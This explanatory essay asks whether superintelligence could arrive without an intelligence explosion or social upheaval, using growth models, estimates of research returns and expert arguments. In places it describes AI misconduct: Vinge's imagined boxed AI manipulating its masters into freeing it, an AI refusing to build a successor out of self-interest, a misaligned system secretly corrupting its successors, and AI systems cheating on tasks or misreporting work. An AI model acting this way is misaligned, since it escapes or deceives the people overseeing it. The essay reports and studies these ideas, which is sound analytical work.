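# Could superintelligence arrive without a Singularity, and could it leave society unchanged?

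## What do "superintelligence" and "Singularity" mean, and why are they expected to come together?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of machine intelligence that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all kinds of thinking. The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine capability rises quickly, feeding on itself, and changes society so much that earlier expectations are no longer a guide. Both ideas took shape in the second half of the twentieth century among statisticians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers. The first describes what a system can do and the second describes what happens to the world, so it takes an argument to show that one would lead to the other. Many people still treat them as a single event, assuming that the upheaval will follow once somebody builds the machine.

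### Superintelligence

The classic definition of superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

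The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept Good's comparison with individuals and specified the range of abilities. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from original scientific work to good judgment and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

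Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, have since used the organisations that Bostrom ruled out as the benchmark for superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, they use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. That excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. As an example of such a collective, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to outperform such groups reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand people working for ten years put in 200,000 years of labour, so the comparison is with an entire research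 field or a large corporation.

The definition limits the human team to 2010 tools because people become more capable with better tools, which would keep raising the standard for superintelligence. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, the team could spend its ten years building a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer, so no machine would ever qualify.

A machine that could outthink every living scientist individually, but not a national research programme, would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by DeepMind's. DeepMind's stricter definition suits the present question better, because nobody would be surprised if a modestly superhuman machine had a modest effect. Genewein and colleagues base that definition loosely on the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.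 Such a score measures how well a system performs, but not how much a better result is worth to anyone. They add that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

### Four senses of "Singularity"

"Singularity" is a looser word, and at least four different things go by that name.

One meaning of "Singularity" is a feedback loop in AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical analysis of the idea, Chalmers treats this loop as the core meaning of the term, whether or not the process also speeds up without limit. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a fast version in which a "seed AI" improves itself in ever faster cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours.

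Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work by its designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the designers would complete infinitely many doublings by then. Chalmers grants that physics forbids the literal result. Ordinary exponential growth does not reach infinity in finite time even in theory. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out that an intelligence doubling every two years would still need twenty years to grow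 a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid take-off, including one that never reaches infinity.

Economists also use "Singularity" in their own sense, to mean output growing many times faster than it does today. Thorstad, who rejects the intelligence explosion, considers such economic claims weaker than claims of an intelligence explosion and, though highly contentious, worth serious consideration. He points to the work of the economist William Nordhaus.

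The last sense of "Singularity" concerns prediction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word, defines it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as a point "where our models must be discarded". He compares the change to the rise of human life on Earth. His lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, allow for a Singularity with a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began and ended.

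An invented case shows that a feedback loop in AI research, rapid economic growth and unpredictability can occur separately. A company keeps its best AI system in a closed building and gives it one job, designing its own successor. The first successor takes a year, the next six months and the next three, until the chips in the building set a limit after six generations. The feedback loop speeds up for almost two years, but nothing becomes infinite. Since no product leaves the building, the economy outside grows at its usual pace and people's forecasts are as reliable as usual. In the opposite case, the company forbids its system to work on AI and has it run mines, factories and laboratories. Economic growth might then multiply without a feedback loop in AI research. Unpredictability can even come without a superhuman machine. Vinge cites a conversation, reported by the mathematician Stanislaw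 Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge comments that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" means the feedback loop alone, and "Singularity" means the loop together with a change in society that contradicts earlier expectations. Chalmers, however, uses "singularity" for the loop.

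### What the arguments for a Singularity establish

Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The first premise is that AI will exist within centuries. The second is that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, because engineers can usually improve whatever method gave them AI. The third is that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+, because a machine better than people at designing machines will produce a still better designer, which will do the same. The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

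Every premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A writer for the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, was exasperated by this, and complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and had then exempted each claim from anything that might stop it from coming true. The published paper answers both complaints, at least partly. It gives the definitions above, though the comparison with a mouse is not really a measurement. It also narrows "defeater" to anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. If smarter machines were impossible, that would refute the argument and would not count as a defeater.

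Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail into three groups.

- Structural obstacles would mean that no ability amplifies itself in the required way. Human intelligence may lie near an upper limit, or people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish. If a first gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5, then 2.5 and so on, the whole endless series leaves the machines only about 21 per cent above the starting point.
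- Correlation obstacles would mean that something does amplify itself but brings little else along. Programming skill might soar while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, to wage war or to make peace stays roughly where it was.
- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters: the capacity exists and nobody exercises it. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will or a contrary will. Governments may forbid the research, or an AI+ may judge that creating a successor is against its own interests.

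He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating better machines might be enough to overcome them if it came first, but other AI+ systems might hold it in check if it came later.

This classification is a good guide to why a chain of ever-better machines might stop, but it covers much less of what any one machine in the chain would do to the world. If an AI+ declined to build a successor, a motivational defeater would have prevented the explosion, but a machine smarter than any human would still exist, and we could not tell from the classification whether it would cure diseases, take over governments or sit idle. Correlation obstacles are the most relevant to that question, since they concern what else a growing ability brings with it. Chalmers says little about the effects of a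 finished superintelligence. He opens his discussion of how to handle the Singularity by stating that AI++ "will have an enormous impact on the world", then asks how to make that impact a good one. In his piece for Edge, Bostrom likewise calls the transition to superintelligence pivotal whether it is abrupt or gradual, because a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than people are.

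In his lecture *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the necessary software. Large automation projects collapse, demand for faster chips disappears because no one can make use of them, and hardware progress stops even though physics would allow more. He describes three broad possibilities for the following millennia: a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, or a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He finds the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, but still thinks the Singularity is the most likely future, barring catastrophe.

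All three futures begin with the failure of strong AI, so Vinge does not consider a world in which it arrives and little happens. One symptom he expected of that failure, that only software engineers would still write software, already looks dated. Genewein and colleagues report AI runs that translated a program of some 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If superintelligence does not bring a Singularity, software may well not be the reason.

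### The chain from intelligence to upheaval

What connects a superintelligence to an upheaval is usually left implicit. Written out, the inference has four links:

1. Ability. The system is far more intelligent than people, so it can achieve far more than they can.
2. Motive. The system, or somebody who controls it, has reason to use that ability on a large scale.
3. Access. The system can reach the world, through machines, networks or people who follow its advice.
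4. Speed. The effects arrive faster than society can adapt to them.

Vinge defends every link in his 1993 essay. He argues for ability by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such experiments faster still would outpace people by a similar margin. He finds the motive in human competition, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. On speed, he expects developments once thought a million years away to arrive within a century.

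His defence of access is the most vivid of these and the least secure. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a thin data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he writes, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. But ten years for the prisoner last about five minutes for the masters, who would scarcely have read the first message, let alone acted on it. Thinking faster gives the prisoner ample time to plan but does not hurry the people who would have to open the door. A prisoner who thought better, not just faster, might still get out, and Vinge himself regards sheer speed as the weaker form of superhumanity.

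Three imagined characters put the chain under strain, each in a different way.

An unimpressive superintelligence would break the ability link because it would think better than the experts but achieve little more as a result. It is hard to see how this could be true of a system that has, by definition, beaten tens of thousands of experts, but noughts and crosses suggests an answer. Any attentive adult can play the game perfectly, so even a superintelligence can do no better than draw against one. A superintelligence could outperform people wherever that is possible and still change little if most of what matters to society were like noughts and crosses, with little room to improve on human performance, or if its better answers took years to build and test. Whether the world is like that is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

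A superintelligence with no goals about people, for or against, would break only part of the motive link described above, because the people who control it may have plenty of reason to use its abilities even if it has none. It could also be indifferent to people and still have strong interests in things they need, such as land or electricity.

The motive link holds for a malicious superintelligence, which values harming people for its own sake and so has a strong reason to act. Malice might even drive an intelligence explosion. Chalmers describes a "singularity bomb", an AI+ that primarily values the destruction of the planet and secondarily values making ever more intelligent systems with the same values until the planet is gone. So malice may not break any of the links. If society carried on much as before in the presence of such a system, it would have to be because the system lacked the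 means to act, somebody had confined it, or its plans required that people notice nothing for now.

### Inactive, inert, and three claims

A superintelligence leaves society unchanged, or is "socially inert", if society develops in much the same way as it would have if nobody had built the system. Comparing society before and after the system was built doesn't isolate the system's effect, because society would have changed anyway.

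A system can be inactive, taking no action that affects people, without being inert in this sense. Suppose a government announces that it has a superintelligence but never switches it on. Rival governments start crash programmes, investors move their money, and students abandon careers they expect the machine to take over. The world then differs greatly from one without the system, even though the system has done nothing. An active system can also be inert, for example if people follow its daily forecasts but human experts would have given the same ones.

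People can fail to notice a change that has remade their lives, so the fact that few notice does not settle the matter either. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection on the economist Robin Hanson's website, suggests that if a fraction of humanity passed "beyond view", the rest would be unaffected and barely aware of it. That might well be true, but if the departing fraction included the doctors and engineers, those left behind would be worse off whether or not they knew why.

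The comparison must also include the cost of building the system. A world that spent a fortune on chips and power stations differs from one that spent the money on something else, so a very expensive machine can hardly be perfectly inert. This is why the definition requires only *much* the same course. The comparison world must also contain no other superintelligence. If five rival companies each own one, removing any single system might change almost nothing, because the other four would do its work, even if the five together might have transformed society.

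"Superintelligence without a Singularity" covers three claims, each requiring more of the world to stay unchanged than the one before.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No explosion | Superintelligence arrives, but without AI improving AI at a rising rate | Successive generations of AI that build better successors, faster and faster |
| No upheaval | Society changes at a pace that lets people's earlier expectations still guide them | Plans, laws and forecasts only a few years old that no longer help anyone |
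| No effect | Superintelligence is socially inert | Any large and lasting difference from a world without superintelligence |

"No effect" implies "no upheaval", at least if the comparison world is itself free of upheaval. "No explosion" implies neither of the others, because people might build a superintelligence by slow, ordinary engineering and it might still overturn their institutions within a decade. Large disruption may not even require superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their own account, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. They think the resulting mass production of cognitive work would affect job markets, education and politics even if AI gained no major new abilities. They also mention the opposite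 possibility, that human-level AI proves to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. That outcome would count as "no upheaval" but would be far from "no effect", since few people would say the internet left society unchanged.

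## Can there be superintelligence without an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is only one route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI: giving present methods more computing power and data, finding better methods, organising many human-level systems into groups, and having AI improve AI, which is the only one that is a feedback loop. All four could happen at once.

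Of the ways to improve AI, adding computing power and data has the longest record. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computation as the year before to get the same result. Multiplying these figures and rounding down gives a tenfold yearly rise in what they call effective compute. After ten years at that rate, the world could run ten billion copies of a system for every one it runs today. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each working far faster than now, would fall short of superintelligence. Although this growth is very fast, it is not an intelligence explosion, because its rate stays the same from year to year.

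In practice the routes would be hard to separate, because human-level systems could do AI research, which would start a feedback loop whether or not anyone planned to rely on it. The outcome would then depend on whether that loop sped up or slowed down.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a common formula for how research effort turns into progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Their 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Apart from a constant that sets the unit of time, the formula is:

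dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is the level of AI software, R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

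Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Whether there is an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of software, which is more than enough to supply the effort for the next round. If r is below 1, each round of improvement supplies less effort than the next one needs.

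In the two cases below λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. They differ only in β.

| | β = 0.8, so r = 1.25 | β = 1.25, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.19 times |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 4.8 years |
| Gain after 2 years | 4.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain after 7 years | about 137,000-fold | 29-fold |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | about 25 years |
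| Long run | infinite after about 7.7 years | growth slows for ever but never stops |

After two years, someone living through either case would have trouble telling which it was, but five years later the difference would be unmistakable. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of the same equation, points out that the formula alone is not enough to determine how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

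The case with r = 0.8 is superintelligence without an explosion, provided that a thousandfold gain in software is enough to produce superintelligence. It should be enough if the number of researchers is what matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million of them. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in a model like this, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is as implausible as it sounds, part of the thousandfold gain must go into making researchers better as well as more numerous.

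### What is known about r

Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, compares his estimate of r with those of Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | growth of software against growth of research inputs | none given | 1 to 4 |
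| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1, so most of the evidence is compatible with both worked cases.

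Chan and colleagues show how fast progress would accelerate if the higher estimates were right. They average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. However, a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas modellers usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which would still ordinarily count as an explosion.

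Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the data. The estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make r too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors who publish in a field. Economists have tested the formula on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

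Tadepalli replaces the single r with two, one for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and one for efficiency, the research output that a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. Both must improve, because the tasks that only people can do limit progress if efficiency alone improves, and the same chips must be spread over more and more tasks if capability alone improves. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and his best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so poorly known. His more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Better measurement of efficiency alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty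 about the outcome.

### Experiments and waiting times

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu examine that constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

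Suppose a company can afford a hundred test runs a year, each one per cent of the size of its main model. A new algorithm then halves the computation needed for any given result. The company can now train a main model that is effectively twice as large, but if each test must still be one per cent of that model's size, it can still afford only a hundred. Ten times as many automated researchers would have to share those hundred tests. If smaller tests predict the behaviour of large models well, the company could run more of them. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet has the data to settle this.

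Tasks that resist automation seem to be less of an obstacle, at least in theory. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware by Davidson and colleagues (2026), in which research can still take off despite such tasks if automation advances quickly enough. Whether automation will advance that quickly is an empirical question.

The time needed to build each new system also limits how fast software can improve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, although it really happens in steps, because each system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with the next one. If every step takes some minimum time and adds a finite amount, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, and the software never becomes infinitely good. The largest training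 runs can now take three months or more. In the case with r = 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes exactly three months, so a loop with quarterly training runs would by then be falling behind the equation.

Ord shows, however, that growth can still outpace any exponential when the cycle time is fixed, because each cycle may improve the software by a larger factor than the one before. A minimum cycle time therefore rules out growth becoming infinite in a finite time, which Chan and colleagues do not believe will happen anyway, but it does not rule out an explosion.

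### How far the loop had gone by 2026

AI companies already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this is speeding up the company's work, but that no AI system can yet design its own successor without help and that such a system is "not inevitable". Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August 2026.

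The 26 per cent comes from an index by Favaro and Wright (2026) at Anthropic. As Tadepalli describes it, they sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. They published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings, which Anthropic acknowledges it made using its own models.

The share of the work that AI does also differs from the gain in speed. If AI finished its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole would be done only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because automation lets a company try things it would otherwise have skipped, or smaller if people spend their time correcting the results. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging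 tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the threshold that matters as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Two of the nine authors say in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that they want to know whether the rapid progress of the past five years is about to accelerate. Chan and colleagues, citing the paper, say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

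Recent acceleration in AI is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because growth in outside inputs, namely staff and computing power, could have produced it without one. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that this length doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Over roughly the later period, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Tadepalli also cites an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46 per cent of the growth in task length, and more computing power for the rest.

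### Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration

Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it would still have to keep accelerating, and Thorstad thinks the case for that is weak. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast they would improve afterwards. As a warning, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating trend to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

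One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth model already allows for this through β. Research on chips became less productive, but chips kept improving at the old pace because companies kept adding researchers and money. In an AI loop, progress itself supplies the additional researchers, so falling productivity does not show that there will be too few of them.

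Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That limit rises as the slow part shrinks, reaching a hundredfold when the slow part is one per cent of the process. Tadepalli's return on capability measures how quickly the human part of AI research is shrinking, and it is above 1 by a larger margin than his other return.

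Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Chess and Go are doubtful examples because their rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The other three fields do not have this problem.

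Thorstad is most persuasive about how long acceleration would last. To defend the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He thinks Bostrom's arguments have a similar fault. For example, Bostrom expects rapid early improvements to a computer emulation of a human brain, but concedes that diminishing returns may soon set in. Modern estimates of r rest on far more data, but they too describe a past period. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

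This counts heavily against growth by many powers of ten, but much less against a burst that makes research ten times faster and then fades. Chan and colleagues would call that burst an explosion, because they count years of progress compressed into months as one, but Thorstad might not, because he has in mind a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow or stop progress beyond human-level AI, together with what might counter each.

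| Bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data from simulations, self-play and AI's own improved output; methods that learn from less |
| Demand for money, chips and energy outgrows supply | Income from AI; greater efficiency; large-scale construction |
| Neural networks of the present kind cannot reach human level | Research on new methods, with help from existing AI |
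| Research gets harder | AI that needs fewer experiments and costs less to run |
| Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Large groups of fast systems; learning by interaction |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work well and quickly enough | AI that writes tests and assists human graders |
| People slow AI down deliberately | Economic and political pressure; international rivalry |

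They regard the importance of every row as an open question. The rows differ in what they would prevent. If neural networks cannot reach human level and nobody finds a better method, there will be neither an explosion nor a superintelligence. If research merely gets harder, the loop may slow to a stop while larger computers and human effort keep producing better systems. This is how the slow case reaches its thousandfold gain.

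The grading problem could produce a more lopsided result, with AI improving more in some fields than in others. A self-improvement loop needs some signal of whether a new system is better than the old one. That signal is easy to get in software and mathematics, where, for example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, but harder to get in diplomacy and management.

### Skills that need practice

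Tom Reed (2026) bases his argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* on that difference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work the necessary records of people doing it do not exist. The internet holds a vast amount of computer code, but what it holds on negotiating or running a company is mostly commentary, and learning from that is like learning chess from the commentary without ever seeing the games.

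Reed argues that more efficient learning would not help where there is nothing to learn from. Nor would simulation, because a simulator would need information that does not exist until real customers, voters or enemies respond. Systems sealed in a data centre would improve their test scores without making real progress. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test.

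The most serious objection is that automated researchers might invent a system that learns any job quickly after starting it. Reed answers that the researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems too strong. People learn occupations that did not exist when their brains evolved, so a learning method can work on kinds of problems it was not developed on. A data centre can also provide a good deal of variety through mathematics, games and software. Reed calls part of his case a guess. Chan and colleagues share his underlying worry, though, and expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

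If Reed is right, superintelligence will arrive as fast as businesses, hospitals and governments adopt AI and share the results. That would make an explosion less likely, but society would still change, because the system would already have worked almost everywhere by the time it became superintelligent. Reed thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in fifty years.

### Systems that decline to build a successor

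A loop might also stop because its systems refuse to continue. Chalmers mentioned that a machine might judge a successor to be against its interests, and Peter Salib develops the idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry that a more intelligent machine with different goals would push them aside. A machine about to build something more intelligent than itself has the same reason to worry, unless it knows how to make the successor share its goals.

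If the machine were already superintelligent when it stopped, there would be superintelligence with no further explosion. But the argument works only if the system has lasting goals of its own and is free to refuse. A company that wanted a successor could train away the reluctance, or give the work to a system that did not care what replaced it. The machine might also find a way to make its successor trustworthy, which would remove its reason to hold back. Chan and colleagues fear a less cooperative solution, in which a system with the wrong goals takes part in the research and secretly corrupts its successors.

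A machine that distrusts new systems would also have little reason to refuse gains in efficiency. If its own system could run on half as many chips, the same hardware could run twice as many copies with the same goals. Tadepalli's results suggest that efficiency is the more likely limit on an explosion, so machines may be least likely to refuse the improvements that an explosion most depends on.

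### Slow by comparison

Many experts once expected superintelligence to arrive well after human-level machines. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 of some 550 people responded. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within two years of being able to do most jobs as well as a typical person, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Yet on average, respondents gave only a 17 per cent chance that human-level machines would have a more or less neutral long-run effect on humanity. Even that figure probably overstates the chance they saw of little happening, because the effect could also be neutral if great benefits and great harms cancelled out.

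The case with r = 0.8 makes their attitude easy to understand. Growth slows from the first day, yet the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run still rises a hundredfold in about eleven and a half years. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Someone who finished training and began a career when the loop started would see the thousandfold gain well before retiring. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Those delays could protect society from sudden change, but the absence of an explosion would not do so by itself.

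## Would far greater intelligence achieve far more?

A superintelligence that took decades to arrive could still transform society, but only if thinking better than people allowed it to do much more than they can. Several writers doubt that it would, because they suspect that each further gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in results. If so, a superintelligence could be unimpressive.

### A ceiling near human level

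François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI's abilities, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, rather than something like height, which could in principle keep increasing. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes the posts on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that clever people still fall a little short of the bound and that machines have greater speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of the benefits of that speed and memory from their tools.

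Smith treats intelligence here as the ability to extract information from data. Suppose somebody tosses a bent coin 100 times to find out how often it lands heads. Counting the heads gives an estimate with a typical error of about five percentage points. With no other information, even a superintelligence could hardly improve on that estimate, which a child who can count could make. Halving the error would take 400 tosses instead of 100.

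The theory of ideal agents supports part of Chollet's claim. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises the weights as observations come in. On average across all those hypotheses, no other method learns more from the same data, so there is an upper bound. But no computer can run AIXI, and we can't tell from the theory how close people are to that bound. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if many systems work together.

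In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of measuring intelligence on a scale. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most other things. Kelly also expects trade-offs. No single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he doubts that a single mind could beat people at every mental one. He adds that other physical quantities have limits, and asks why the limit of intelligence should not be at our own level or just above it.

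Superintelligence does not require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale, because a system could outperform people at each kind of thinking separately. Trade-offs are a more serious objection, but they matter less if the system consists of many specialists, which the DeepMind definition allows. Even if intelligence has a limit, that limit may be far above human ability. Speed also has a limit, but light travels about 30 million times as fast as a good sprinter. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong, because so little is known about what intelligence is.

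### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a claim that is easier to test in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that few real tasks are so constrained by human limitations that AI could far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many other areas, they think, trained people are already close to the irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove with the information available.

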